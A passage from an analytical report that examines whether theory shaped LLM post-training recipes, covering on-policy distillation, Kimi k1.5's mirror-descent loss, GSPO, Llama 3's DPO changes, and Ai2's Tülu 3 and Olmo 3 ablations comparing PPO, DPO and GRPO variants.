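
### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

For V3.2, DeepSeek already trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, logic and three kinds of agent work, among other tasks. It then trained the final model to imitate answers the specialists wrote. DeepSeek found that this left the model only slightly worse than the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

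Under multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek adopted for V4, the final model writes the answers and the specialists correct them. For a prompt $x$ in a field with teacher $T$, the loss adds up the KL distance between student and teacher at every position of the student's own answer:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t})\big)$$

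A developer can estimate each distance from the one token that the student generated, or calculate it over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the student assigns probabilities of 90% and 10% to two possible next words, while the teacher assigns 50% to each. Nine times out of ten the student generates the first word, and the estimate is $\log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$. One time in ten it generates the second, and the estimate is $\log(0.1/0.5) = -1.61$. The average, 0.37, is correct, but any single estimate is far off, and most of the time the student gets no direct signal about the word it generates too rarely.

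DeepSeek chose the full calculation for V4. This is computationally demanding because more than ten large teachers must supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, DeepSeek stored each teacher's last internal state and rebuilt the probabilities from it, loaded a teacher's weights only when needed, sorted the samples by teacher and wrote special code for the exact KL calculation. DeepSeek probably did this extra work because it thought the simpler estimate was inadequate. That judgment about approximation error could have come from theory, failed runs or both.

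The closest older theory is the 2011 work on imitation learning that the makers of Solar Open 2 cite. Suppose a model learns only from a teacher's answers and has a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each token. After a mistake, it is in a situation that the teacher's answers never covered, and in the worst case every later token is bad too. For answers of $T$ tokens and an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the worst-case number of bad tokens per answer grows like $\varepsilon T^2$, which is about 100 for a 1,000-token answer. A model that receives corrections on its own answers can learn to recover, and then the number grows like $\varepsilon T$, which is 0.1 for an answer of the same length.

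The theorem fits DeepSeek's move from V3.2 to V4 well. But V3.2's small gap suggests that the worst case had not occurred, so DeepSeek isn't known to have had the problem the theorem describes. The approach also lets separate teams each train a specialist without disturbing the others' work, and Nvidia and other companies could have adopted it for that practical reason alone.

Theory written for these recipes appeared after them. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (August 2026) studies the one-token estimate, which takes little compute, and *Janus-MOPD* (November 2026) studies how a student learns from several teachers. Both cite the MiMo-V2-Flash and V4 reports, as well as a 2024 paper by Agarwal and colleagues on distilling language models with their own answers. That 2024 paper is a more plausible source for the recipes than either analysis.

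### Kimi k1.5 and mirror descent

Reports from other companies sometimes give a full theoretical derivation. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, January 2025) derives the training loss of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The derivation starts from mirror descent, an optimization method that takes small steps and penalizes each step for its distance from the last position. Mirror descent is much older than language models, and the reinforcement-learning versions cited in the paper date from around 2019 and 2020.

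In each round of training, the aim is to maximize reward minus $\tau$ times the KL distance from $\pi_i$, the model at the start of the round. The best policy has the same form as in the derivation of DPO:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_i(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Taking logarithms gives an equation that holds for every answer, and the loss is the squared amount by which the current model violates it:

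$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \tau\log Z(x) - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_i(y|x)}\right)^2\right]$$

DPO compares two answers, so $Z$ cancels. Here the answers come one at a time, so $Z$ has to be estimated or replaced. Du and colleagues could have estimated it from a sample of answers, but they found that the sample's average reward worked well in place of $\tau\log Z$ and used that.

The average reward and the exact term are close only when $\tau$ is large. If the model gets a question right half the time, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.5. The exact term is 0.51 at $\tau = 10$, 0.62 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.93 at $\tau = 0.1$. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, each starting at 50%. At $\tau = 0.1$, the exact loss is lowest when the wrong answer's probability is about 0.005%, while the shortcut's loss is lowest at about 0.3%,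 so the shortcut makes training gentler.

*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* offered an explanation of this in February 2026, a year after the report. In November, Huang and colleagues showed that when any substitute is used for the exact term, the loss of the derivation's target policy equals the substitute's average squared error. In the example, that loss is $0.43^2$, or about 0.19, whereas with the exact term it would be zero.

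The form of the update gives some evidence that the derivation came before the experiments. With the shortcut in place, the update amounts to an ordinary policy gradient with the average reward as its baseline, plus a penalty on the square of the log-ratio. Du and colleagues point out this resemblance. The baseline is not evidence of a prior derivation, because GRPO uses the same one without mirror descent. The squared log-ratio is better evidence, because it follows directly from the derivation, and a team that had started from GRPO or PPO would more naturally have kept a KL penalty. But engineers use squared penalties for many purposes, so it is weaker evidence than χPO's $z + \log z$ would be.

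Du and colleagues compared their optimizer only with ReST, which imitates the best sampled answers and never makes bad ones less likely. Their method learned from fewer samples. This result supports making bad answers less likely, as GRPO and PPO also do, but it isn't evidence for mirror descent in particular. The derivation probably did shape the loss, since its ingredients predated the loss and one of its odder features survived. But Du and colleagues abandoned the exact formula as soon as something simpler worked.

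### GSPO and importance sampling

Qwen, Alibaba's model team, introduced an algorithm called group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) in July 2025. The team began its announcement by reporting that long training runs with GRPO had become unstable and the models had collapsed beyond recovery.

Qwen's explanation rests on importance sampling. To estimate an average under a new model from answers that an old model wrote, one weights each answer by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The weights are right only on average, over many samples. GRPO applies a separate ratio to every token, and at any given point in an answer it has just one sample of the next token. Qwen argued that such ratios mostly add noise, which builds up over long answers. Since the reward belongs to the whole answer, the ratio should too:

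$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y|x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Importance sampling justifies the ratio inside the brackets but not the exponent. If each token of a 1,000-token answer becomes 1% more likely, the correct weight for the answer is about 21,000, but GSPO uses 1.01. The exponent keeps the weights manageable, but they are no longer correct under importance sampling. The exponent also changes the scale of the limit on step size. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, warns that a team that forgets to adjust the limit can ruin a run without noticing the cause.

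The same work offers a different explanation for the collapse. In a mixture-of-experts model, roughly 10% of tokens switch to different experts at each update. Their old and new probabilities then come from different subnetworks, so the ratio between them is meaningless. A run with plain GRPO collapsed at step 10. This explanation applies only to models that route tokens to experts, whereas Qwen's argument should apply to any model that gives long answers.

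DeepSeek's experience favours the routing explanation. V3.2 is also a mixture-of-experts model, and DeepSeek kept the token-level ratios but forced each token through the same experts as before. DeepSeek then trained the model for thousands of steps. If noisy token-level ratios were enough to destroy a run, this one should have failed too. The comparison isn't clean, because DeepSeek also dropped some of the most outdated answers. Still, it suggests that GSPO may work because an average over a whole answer is less sensitive to a few corrupted tokens, which is a narrower reason than the one Qwen gave.

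Part of Qwen's criticism holds up regardless. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (October 2025) examines what a token's ratio is supposed to correct when every token in the answer has the same advantage, and shows that the ratio then acts as a weight on the token's update. A token with a ratio of 1.2 counts 1.5 times as much as one with a ratio of 0.8, whether or not it did more to produce the right answer.

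In the most natural reading of Qwen's account, the failure came first, followed by the theoretical diagnosis and then the new algorithm. This order is believable because companies have little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. If so, theory did influence the recipe, but through a loosely applied textbook principle, and no recent theorem was necessary. It is harder to say how much GSPO contributed to Qwen's models. *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Alibaba used it for the updated Qwen3 models but did not disclose their training data and methods.

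### Dating Llama 3's likelihood term

Dates can sometimes rule out an influence. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024), Meta describes adding a supervised term on the preferred answer to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2. Meta writes that this preserves the desired formatting and prevents "the decrease of log probability of chosen responses". Razin and colleagues later named this decrease likelihood displacement.

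Razin and colleagues published their theoretical analysis in October 2024, three months after Meta's report, so it can't explain Meta's choice, even though it matches the recipe very well.

Meta cites two earlier papers for the term, one by Pal and colleagues from February 2024 and one by Pang and colleagues from April 2024. Pang and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, had added nearly the same term to DPO for reasoning tasks and found that it mattered a great deal. Both papers are early enough to have shaped the recipe, and the idea could have reached the Llama team through colleagues.

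Some of the theory here came before the practice. Before running experiments, Pal and colleagues showed from the form of the DPO loss that it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the likelihood of the rejected answer falls even more. This result is simpler than the later analysis, which predicts when the effect will be severe, but it was public five months before Meta's report, and Meta cites the paper for this problem.

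The χPO paper criticizes earlier proofs that adding a supervised term to DPO limits over-optimization, at least one of which appeared in May 2024. That proof could also have influenced Meta, but this is unlikely because Meta would have had only two months to change a recipe with six rounds of training. Meta also doesn't mention the proof when explaining the term.

So the October theory is ruled out, and the papers by Pal and Pang and their colleagues are the best candidates. The team may not have needed even those, since it might have added the term by trial and error and looked for citations later.

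Publication dates also leave it uncertain when the work was done. Meta made its choice some time before July, which strengthens the case that the October paper didn't influence it, but Razin and colleagues had their ideas some time before October, which weakens that case slightly. The date can also depend on which version of a report is used. The reference list of *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* shows that the DeepSeek-V4 report was online by 14 May 2026, so dating it by the June version of *DeepSeek-V4* would be several weeks late.

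Meta also changed DPO by leaving formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer, out of the loss. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, and Meta hypothesized that DPO was pushing their probability up and down at the same time. Razin and colleagues later gave a similar explanation, tracing displacement to what the two answers have in common, so in this case practitioners had part of the idea before theorists did.

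Meta could hardly have taken the coverage theorem into account when it chose DPO over online training, because Song and colleagues published the theorem only in June 2024. The choice therefore doesn't show that it had no effect. Meta tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computing and did better, especially at following instructions. Meta also trained mostly on the latest preference data, with answers from the best models of the previous rounds. This keeps the stored answers close to what the current model would write, which removes much of the problem that the theorem describes.

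### From open labs to closed ones

These reports may not reflect what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. In the V3.2 report, DeepSeek wrote that closed models were improving faster than open ones, and that open developers spent too little computing on post-training. It put its own post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining.

The best algorithm for a lab can depend on how much hardware it has. Shao and colleagues designed GRPO partly to save memory by removing PPO's value model. A lab with more hardware could keep the value model, and might prefer to, since a good one can identify which tokens helped. GRPO's popularity among open developers is therefore weak evidence that closed labs use it.

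The data differ too. DeepSeek took the prompts for its agent tasks from the internet or generated them, and used none from real users. OpenAI has listed user data among its sources and has far more users to learn from. Closed labs may therefore rely on human preferences more than the open recipes suggest, and results about fitting preferences could matter more to them. Staffing could raise or lower theory's influence. A large team can test more alternatives, so it needs theory less to choose between them, but it can also afford to employ theorists.

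Published recipes are also selective. A company that wants attention, recruits or users will describe methods that worked, and a derivation makes an algorithm look more principled than a long table of trials would. Developers also copy each other. If five reports describe multi-teacher distillation, but four of the teams had read the first report, they are much weaker evidence that it is the best method than five independent findings would be.

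Even well-connected outsiders have little to check such inferences against. In the podcast *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert and JS Denain of the research group Epoch AI discussed what OpenAI and Anthropic might be measuring internally. Denain could suggest kinds of measurements but not report any, and Lambert said they lacked the internal information.

Open labs' reports are a better guide to the problems closed labs face than to the solutions they choose. The mistake in the gradient of GRPO's KL penalty follows from algebra, so it affects anyone who uses the same estimator in the same way. Any lab that trains a mixture-of-experts model with reinforcement learning has to deal with tokens that switch experts. But DeepSeek dealt with this by holding the routing fixed, while Qwen changed the importance ratio. Someone who had read only DeepSeek's report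 would have guessed wrong about Qwen, and has no better basis for a guess about OpenAI.

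## Rerunnable recipes and controlled comparisons

DeepSeek dropped the standard deviation from GRPO without publishing a test of whether this helped. Nobody outside the company can run that test on DeepSeek's own model, because the test requires the data, the training code and a copy of the model from just before the change. The nonprofit institute Ai2 has released these kinds of materials for two families of models.

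*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ai2 published the version of the model from each stage, at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, along with the prompts, preference pairs, reward model, code and tests. At the time, developers had not released the post-training data for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applies the recipe to Ai2's own base models. Ai2's *Olmo 3* report (December 2025) updates it for models that reason at length before they answer.

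Ai2 also released Olmo 3's pretraining data, which helps outsiders judge whether a gain is real. Other researchers had found that some models improve on a benchmark even when the rewards are unrelated to answer quality. One explanation is that the pretraining data included the test questions, and further training only brings back memorized answers. Ai2 removed overlaps between its training data and the tests, then trained Olmo 3 with rewards assigned at random. Scores stayed flat or fell, which is good evidence that the gains from real rewards did not come from memorized answers.

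### Choosing a preference loss for Tülu 3

In an early experiment, the Tülu 3 team took one fine-tuned model and one public preference dataset, UltraFeedback, and tried four algorithms. Two were standard DPO and PPO. Another was SimPO, which drops the reference model and compares the answers' average log-probability per token. The last was length-normalized DPO, which divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

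$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log z_w - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log z_l\right)$$

In standard DPO, if every token becomes 1% more likely, the implicit score of a 400-token answer rises four times as much as that of a 100-token answer. Dividing by length removes this difference. Lambert and colleagues justify the change by the intuition that it should counteract the tendency of people and models to prefer longer answers. The change also calls for a larger $\beta$. With $\beta = 5$, each token of a 50-token answer counts as much as under standard DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, and each token of a 500-token answer counts a tenth as much.

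| Algorithm | Settings tried | Passes over the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 1 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| Standard DPO | 1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 1 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 3 | 46.8 to 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 1 | 1 | 57.3 |

Only length-normalized DPO beat the starting model, so the team adopted it. But the settings mattered more than the algorithm. With the same learning rate and $\beta$, length-normalized DPO scored 57.3 with one pass over the data and 53.4 with three. When it used three passes and the same learning rate as standard DPO, its best score was 55.7, half a point above standard DPO. The table has no single-pass run of standard DPO, so it can't show how much of the 57.3 came from dividing by length and how much from stopping early. The dataset and code are public, so others could run the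 missing experiment.

The IPO analysis of near-certain preferences would also suggest stopping early, but a team that tries several settings will notice the difference without it. SimPO's poor result may also have a link to theory, because SimPO compares average log-probabilities, as did the loss that made models collapse in Li and colleagues' 2026 driving experiments. The average scores don't show whether anything similar happened here.

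Later in development, the team compared PPO and DPO again, using the same prompts and a reward model fitted to the same preference pairs. PPO scored slightly lower and used 14 times as much computing, taking about 28 hours on two machines where DPO took 4 hours on one. The team trained the reward model only once and conceded that PPO might do better with more tuning. It chose DPO mainly because DPO needed less computing. The coverage theorem, which favours online training, had been public for five months.

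This is a fuller account of a decision than any closed lab has given, but it still has gaps. The acknowledgements thank John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, "for extremely useful advice" but don't describe the advice, and releasing code would not reveal it.

### Olmo 3's changes to GRPO

For Olmo 3, Ai2 replaced PPO with a modified GRPO and named a source for most of the changes. Several come from DAPO, a 2025 recipe by Yu and colleagues for large-scale reinforcement learning. One comes from Liu and colleagues' analysis of GRPO's biases, and one from Yao and colleagues' work on the mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them.

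| Change to GRPO | Source named | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Drop questions whose answers all score the same | DAPO | They produce no gradient |
| Refill the batch with other questions | Ai2's own method, based on DAPO | The batch size stays constant |
| Give every token the same weight | DAPO | Avoids a bias related to length |
| Don't divide by the standard deviation | Liu and colleagues | Avoids a bias toward very easy and very hard questions |
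| Raise the upper limit on step size | DAPO | Allows larger updates |
| Remove the KL penalty | DAPO, Liu and colleagues, GLM-4.5 | Common practice; less restricted updates |
| Reweight for the software mismatch | Yao and colleagues | The two programs compute different probabilities |

Dropping the division by the standard deviation is the best public example of a mathematical analysis leading to a change in a recipe. The change is specific, it came after the analysis, and the stated reason for it is theoretical. Tülu 3's version of PPO, from November 2024, still divided advantages by their standard deviation, although not within groups of answers to one question as GRPO does. Liu and colleagues published their analysis in March 2025. In the December report, the Olmo team writes that it is following them and repeats their objection to the division.

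Olmo 3 takes its length correction from DAPO, dividing by the total number of tokens. Liu and colleagues recommended dividing by a fixed constant, but both methods remove the bias. A reader who saw that both biases had disappeared might credit Liu and colleagues with both changes, but the report cites them for only one. The report is slightly inconsistent about whether the total covers the whole batch, as in the text, or one group of answers, as in the formula. Readers can check this in Olmo 3's public training code, whereas they can't settle a similar ambiguity in the R1 report from the released weights.

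The evidence still falls short of the strict standard of influence, because Ai2 published no run of Olmo 3 with the standard deviation restored. The team explains that reinforcement-learning experiments were too long and expensive to test every choice, and that it mostly tried new algorithms on mathematics alone. Of the changes in the table, only refilling batches has its own published ablation, which found that the change kept batches full and made the loss much steadier. DeepSeek also stopped dividing by the standard deviation in V3.2 in the same month, without citing Liu and colleagues, so a team might make this change without their analysis. Still, the analysis most likely changed Ai2's recipe, if only by making the change happen sooner.

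The release also contains an accidental test of the reweighting. Ai2 first trained its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model without it, in about 15 days. It later repeated the run with the reweighting, on newer infrastructure, and reached similar performance in 6 days. The reweighting has a sound theoretical justification but made no visible difference to the scores. The two changes may have cancelled out, because the newer infrastructure also updated the model while it was still writing answers, which makes the mismatch worse.

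Removing the KL penalty goes against much of the theory. Most results on coverage and over-optimization concern how to keep a model close to its reference, and some imply that the usual penalty is too weak. The Olmo team nevertheless found that it could drop the penalty without over-optimization or instability. Its explanation involves the mix of training tasks. When the team trained on instruction-following tasks alone, scores for following instructions rose but scores on a chat test fell. Mixing in other tasks prevented the drop. A theorem about the best form of penalty offers little guidance on a recipe that controls drift by varying the tasks.

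### Olmo 3's preference data

The case for influence is stronger for the preference data, because here Ai2 published the ablations. The team first tried to modernize its older data by using better models to write the answers and a better model to judge them. This achieved nothing, and the team suspected that all the answers had become so good that the preferred and rejected ones hardly differed. It then applied the delta learning hypothesis and deliberately widened the gap in quality. These are the average scores of a 7-billion-parameter development model:

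| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (after supervised fine-tuning) | 51.9 |
| Older data from OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Better writers and judge | 55.4 |
| Also include weak models among the writers | 56.3 |
| Also use the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Pairs chosen only by model size | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and size-based pairs together | 60.4 |

For the reasoning model, the team took the preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Imitating the larger model's answers lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training with DPO to prefer them over the smaller model's answers raised it to 72.9.

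Here a citation appears beside an ablation, the combination that raised the chance of influence from 10% to 77% in the earlier illustration. Scott Geng, who proposed the hypothesis, is also listed as a core contributor to Olmo 3, so the team certainly knew the idea. The failed attempt also suggests what the team would have used otherwise, at least for a while. The main reason to doubt the hypothesis's influence is still that SmolLM3's developers arrived at a similar method.

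The report's one citation of IPO is much weaker evidence. The Olmo team found that scores on two tests stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, and calls this consistent with theoretical results by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues and by Geng and colleagues. The theory fits unusually well, because when model size decides every comparison, the larger model's answer always wins, which is when DPO's KL penalty stops working. But the team doesn't give the theory as its reason for making the measurement. Ai2 had already found in 2024 that one pass over the data worked better than three, and it chose the amount of data for Olmo 3 by trying several amounts.

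Theory could also have led the team to a different choice. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend keeping the pairs with the *smallest* gap between the two answers' implicit scores because, they argue, the DPO gradient gives these pairs the most weight. In most of their tests, training on the 10% of pairs chosen this way worked better than training on the full dataset.

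The two pieces of advice are compatible because delta learning concerns the actual difference in quality between two answers, while Qi and colleagues measure how far apart an already trained model rates them. A pair can differ greatly in quality without the model having learned to distinguish the answers. The gradient argument is also incomplete, since the size of the gradient depends on how differently the two answers respond to an update, and two nearly identical answers would teach the model very little however heavily the pair was weighted. Still, a team could have cited theory for preferring either easy or hard pairs, so a citation found afterwards would be weak evidence of how it chose.

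The Olmo team writes that theory for post-training, and for reinforcement learning in particular, is "less developed", and that it therefore had to find good settings by running each stage several times. For supervised fine-tuning alone, it tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 processors for 36 hours. It chose the final model partly through what it calls "vibe tests", in which people read the models' answers.

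### PPO against DPO

Ai2 also produced one of the most careful comparisons of PPO and DPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter starting model with each algorithm on each of five datasets. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, used the same pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model, and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks.

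| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO in every comparison, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered far more, as models trained with DPO on 14 different datasets scored from 51.5 to 61.0.

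The result agrees in direction with the coverage theorem, but the theorem allows DPO to fail without limit, and the observed loss was only 0.7 points. The breakdown by skill somewhat better fits the idea that judging is easier than writing. PPO gained 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, where a good answer may be easier to recognize than to produce. Neither theory predicted that PPO would lose 2.5 points in truthfulness.

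Ivison and colleagues also tested whether a better reward model produces a better trained model, by replacing their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one. When they used the reward model to pick the best of several sampled answers, the gain over the starting model rose from 5.8 points to 10.3. When they used it for PPO, the average score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, although grade-school maths improved from 53 to 58. The theory guarantees that a more accurate reward model lowers the *maximum* loss, but not that the trained model will improve, and here most of the reward model's improvement did not carry over to the trained model.

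In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu and colleagues (2024) argued for PPO with a small counterexample in which DPO can put 90% of its probability on an answer that the reference model never gives. The coverage theorem generalized this kind of counterexample two months later. The paper's experiments on dialogue and programming also favoured PPO.

The ranking did not hold for long. Five months after Ivison and colleagues' comparison, the Tülu 3 team, which included several of the same people, ran the experiments described above. On a newer 8-billion-parameter model, PPO with settings taken from the earlier study still scored slightly higher than standard DPO, at 55.5 against 55.2, but length-normalized DPO beat both. So "PPO beats DPO" was true of the versions people had tuned by June 2024, but a new DPO variant trained with one pass over the data overturned it.

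The question is now mostly historical. Most leading recipes use reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable answers, however they handle preferences, and Olmo 3's results suggest that preference training and reinforcement learning complement each other. Its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning. DPO alone raised this to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. These are single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

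### Online against offline data

PPO and DPO differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of fresh answers. Tang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried to isolate it in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They first confirmed that online methods had a clear advantage, then ran ablations to test possible causes. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the stored data could convincingly explain the gap by itself.

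This seems at odds with the coverage theorem, which appeared the following month, but doesn't contradict it. The theorem proves that poor coverage can ruin an offline method, not that it is the reason offline methods lose in ordinary training. A lab that read the theorem as a diagnosis and spent its money on wider data might have been disappointed. HyPO's failure to catch up with PPO also suggests that fixing coverage may not be enough to close the gap.

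Tang and colleagues also found that offline training made models good at telling which of two answers was better but worse at writing answers, while online training did the reverse. This conflicts with the derivation of DPO, in which a policy is also a reward model, so the two abilities should improve together. The finding fits later work on likelihood displacement, in which the loss can fall while probability moves to answers that nobody compared.

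Tülu 3 tested two ways to use a model's own answers with less compute. In one, the team collected preference pairs in which one answer came from the model that DPO would then train. Including these pairs gave better results than using only answers from other models. The data were still offline, because the team collected the answers before DPO began. In the final mixture, about 19,000 of these pairs and about 97,000 pairs without the model's own answers reused prompts from fine-tuning.

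The other was online DPO, in which the current model writes two answers during training and a reward model picks the better one. After 200,000 training episodes on maths problems, scores on grade-school maths had barely moved and scores on harder problems had fallen, although a simple reading of the theory would predict an improvement because the answers came from the current model. Such answers help only if the reward model is reliable. The team stopped after these first results, and a better reward model or other settings might have changed the outcome.

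Practitioners have since moved towards training on fresh answers anyway, most visibly in the multi-teacher distillation recipes of 2026. These recipes support the broad 2024 finding that training on a model's own answers helps, but they do little to settle why it helps.

### Scaling reinforcement-learning compute

The comparisons so far each test one amount of training. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, asked how the comparison between two recipes changes as training continues. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by one AI chip, to vary many common design choices. For each one, they fitted an S-shaped curve, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first posted in 2024 and since updated, gives as

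$$r_C = r_0 + \frac{A - r_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent, $r_0$ is the starting score, and $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

The formula shows how a short experiment can pick the wrong recipe. Suppose two recipes start at 30% with $B = 1$. Recipe X has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point after 1,000 GPU-hours. Recipe Y has a ceiling of 70% but needs 4,000. (These numbers are invented.)

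| GPU-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45% | 38% |
| 8,000 | 57% | 57% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 68% |

A team that stopped at 1,000 GPU-hours would choose X and get the worse model. According to the survey, larger batches and longer answers behave like Y in the study, since they slow early progress but raise the performance a model can eventually reach. Model size had the largest effect. A mixture-of-experts model needed a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to overtake an 8-billion-parameter model.

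Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. The scores closely followed the curve extrapolated from earlier in the run. This gives reinforcement learning something like the predictability OpenAI reported for GPT-4's pretraining. But the curve comes from measurements, and none of the preference theorems predicted its shape or ceiling. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) builds on this line of work and studies how best to allocate compute for sampling answers.

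### How far the results carry

Many of the differences in these experiments are smaller than the effect of choices unrelated to the algorithm. When the Tülu 3 team repeated supervised fine-tuning of its 70-billion-parameter model with three random seeds, average scores ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. That 2.6-point range is almost four times PPO's average advantage over DPO in Ivison and colleagues' study, although the two studies used different training stages, models and tests. Averaging over five datasets helps, but a difference of a point or less in a single comparison is close to a tie.

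Unequal tuning is harder to notice. The Tülu 3 team tried six settings for length-normalized DPO and one for standard DPO. If the team had tried only one unlucky setting for the length-normalized version, it could have recorded a score of 46.8 and rejected the method it ended up using. Settings that work well on one data mixture also don't always work well on another. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ scored higher than $2 \times 10^{-7}$ on one mixture of preference data (72.7 to 71.2) and lower on another (71.1 to 74.4).

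The size of an effect can also vary with model size. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised Tülu 3's score on MATH by 1.7 points at 8 billion parameters, 0.7 at 70 billion and 7.4 at 405 billion. The reinforcement learning data for the largest model contained only MATH problems, which may explain part of its larger gain. Training length matters too. Ai2 stopped its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the run to 2,300 steps for a later release. The score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and the model was still improving when the computing budget ran out.

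Frontier training has moved further from these experiments since then. A Microsoft AI chart in Lambert's November 2026 talk shows how long a model took per attempt at a task in a production run. The median was 7 minutes for maths and science, and 93 minutes, with 249 turns, for software engineering. Most public comparisons involve single answers that take far less time. Lambert also warned that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming too expensive for open research, as pretraining had by early 2023.

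Some findings do hold across scales, which is the best reply to these doubts. DPO raised Tülu 3's average score at all three model sizes, even though the team tuned most of the recipe on the smallest. Ai2 developed Olmo 3's recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to a 32-billion-parameter model. ScaleRL followed its predicted curve on two very different models. When an effect keeps the same sign over a wide range of sizes, we can reasonably expect it to do so at the next size up, especially if someone has successfully predicted a long run from a short one. This inference is more reliable for broad choices, such as whether to include a preference stage, than for differences of half a point between two losses.

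The reply supports predictions about which methods would work in a closed lab, but it doesn't explain why the lab adopted them. If an effect appears at every scale, a well-funded team is likely to find it in its own experiments, with or without a theorem. So the more reliable an ablation is, the less a lab's use of the same method reveals about theory's influence.

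## Job postings, staff moves and researchers' statements

A closed lab can keep its ablations private, but it has to describe a little of the work in its job postings. Its researchers also change jobs, teach and give interviews. Outsiders have used all of this to guess at recipes that the labs don't publish.

### Two surveys of job postings

The research group Epoch AI has twice tried to infer companies' plans from their careers pages. For *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) collected the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March. Their findings mostly concern business. Sales and related work made up 31% of open roles at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, while research made up 12% and 7%. OpenAI's 21 chip development roles were 3% of its list, which implies about 700 roles in total and about 50 in research.

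Some of the research roles involve post-training. Anthropic was hiring for a team that builds reinforcement-learning environments (tasks in which a model acts and receives a score) and for another that builds very realistic settings for long tasks. OpenAI was hiring for a Synthetic RL team, which works with self-play, simulators and synthetic feedback. xAI had 27 openings for work on human data, while the other three companies had no dedicated roles for human labellers.

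The demand for environments fits the general move from human comparisons toward scored tasks. The lack of job postings for labelling at labs other than xAI is easier to misread. Denain and Hutcheson note that these labs also use human labelling on a large scale, but tend to outsource it or hire for it less visibly. A theorem about fitting preferences could therefore matter just as much at OpenAI as at xAI.

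Denain and Hutcheson also warn that a posting describes a job a company wants to fill, not the people it already has. A team with 20 openings may be large and growing, or may not exist yet, and a single listing may lead to ten hires or none. They find postings most informative about new projects. That is a drawback here, because the question is what a recipe already contains.

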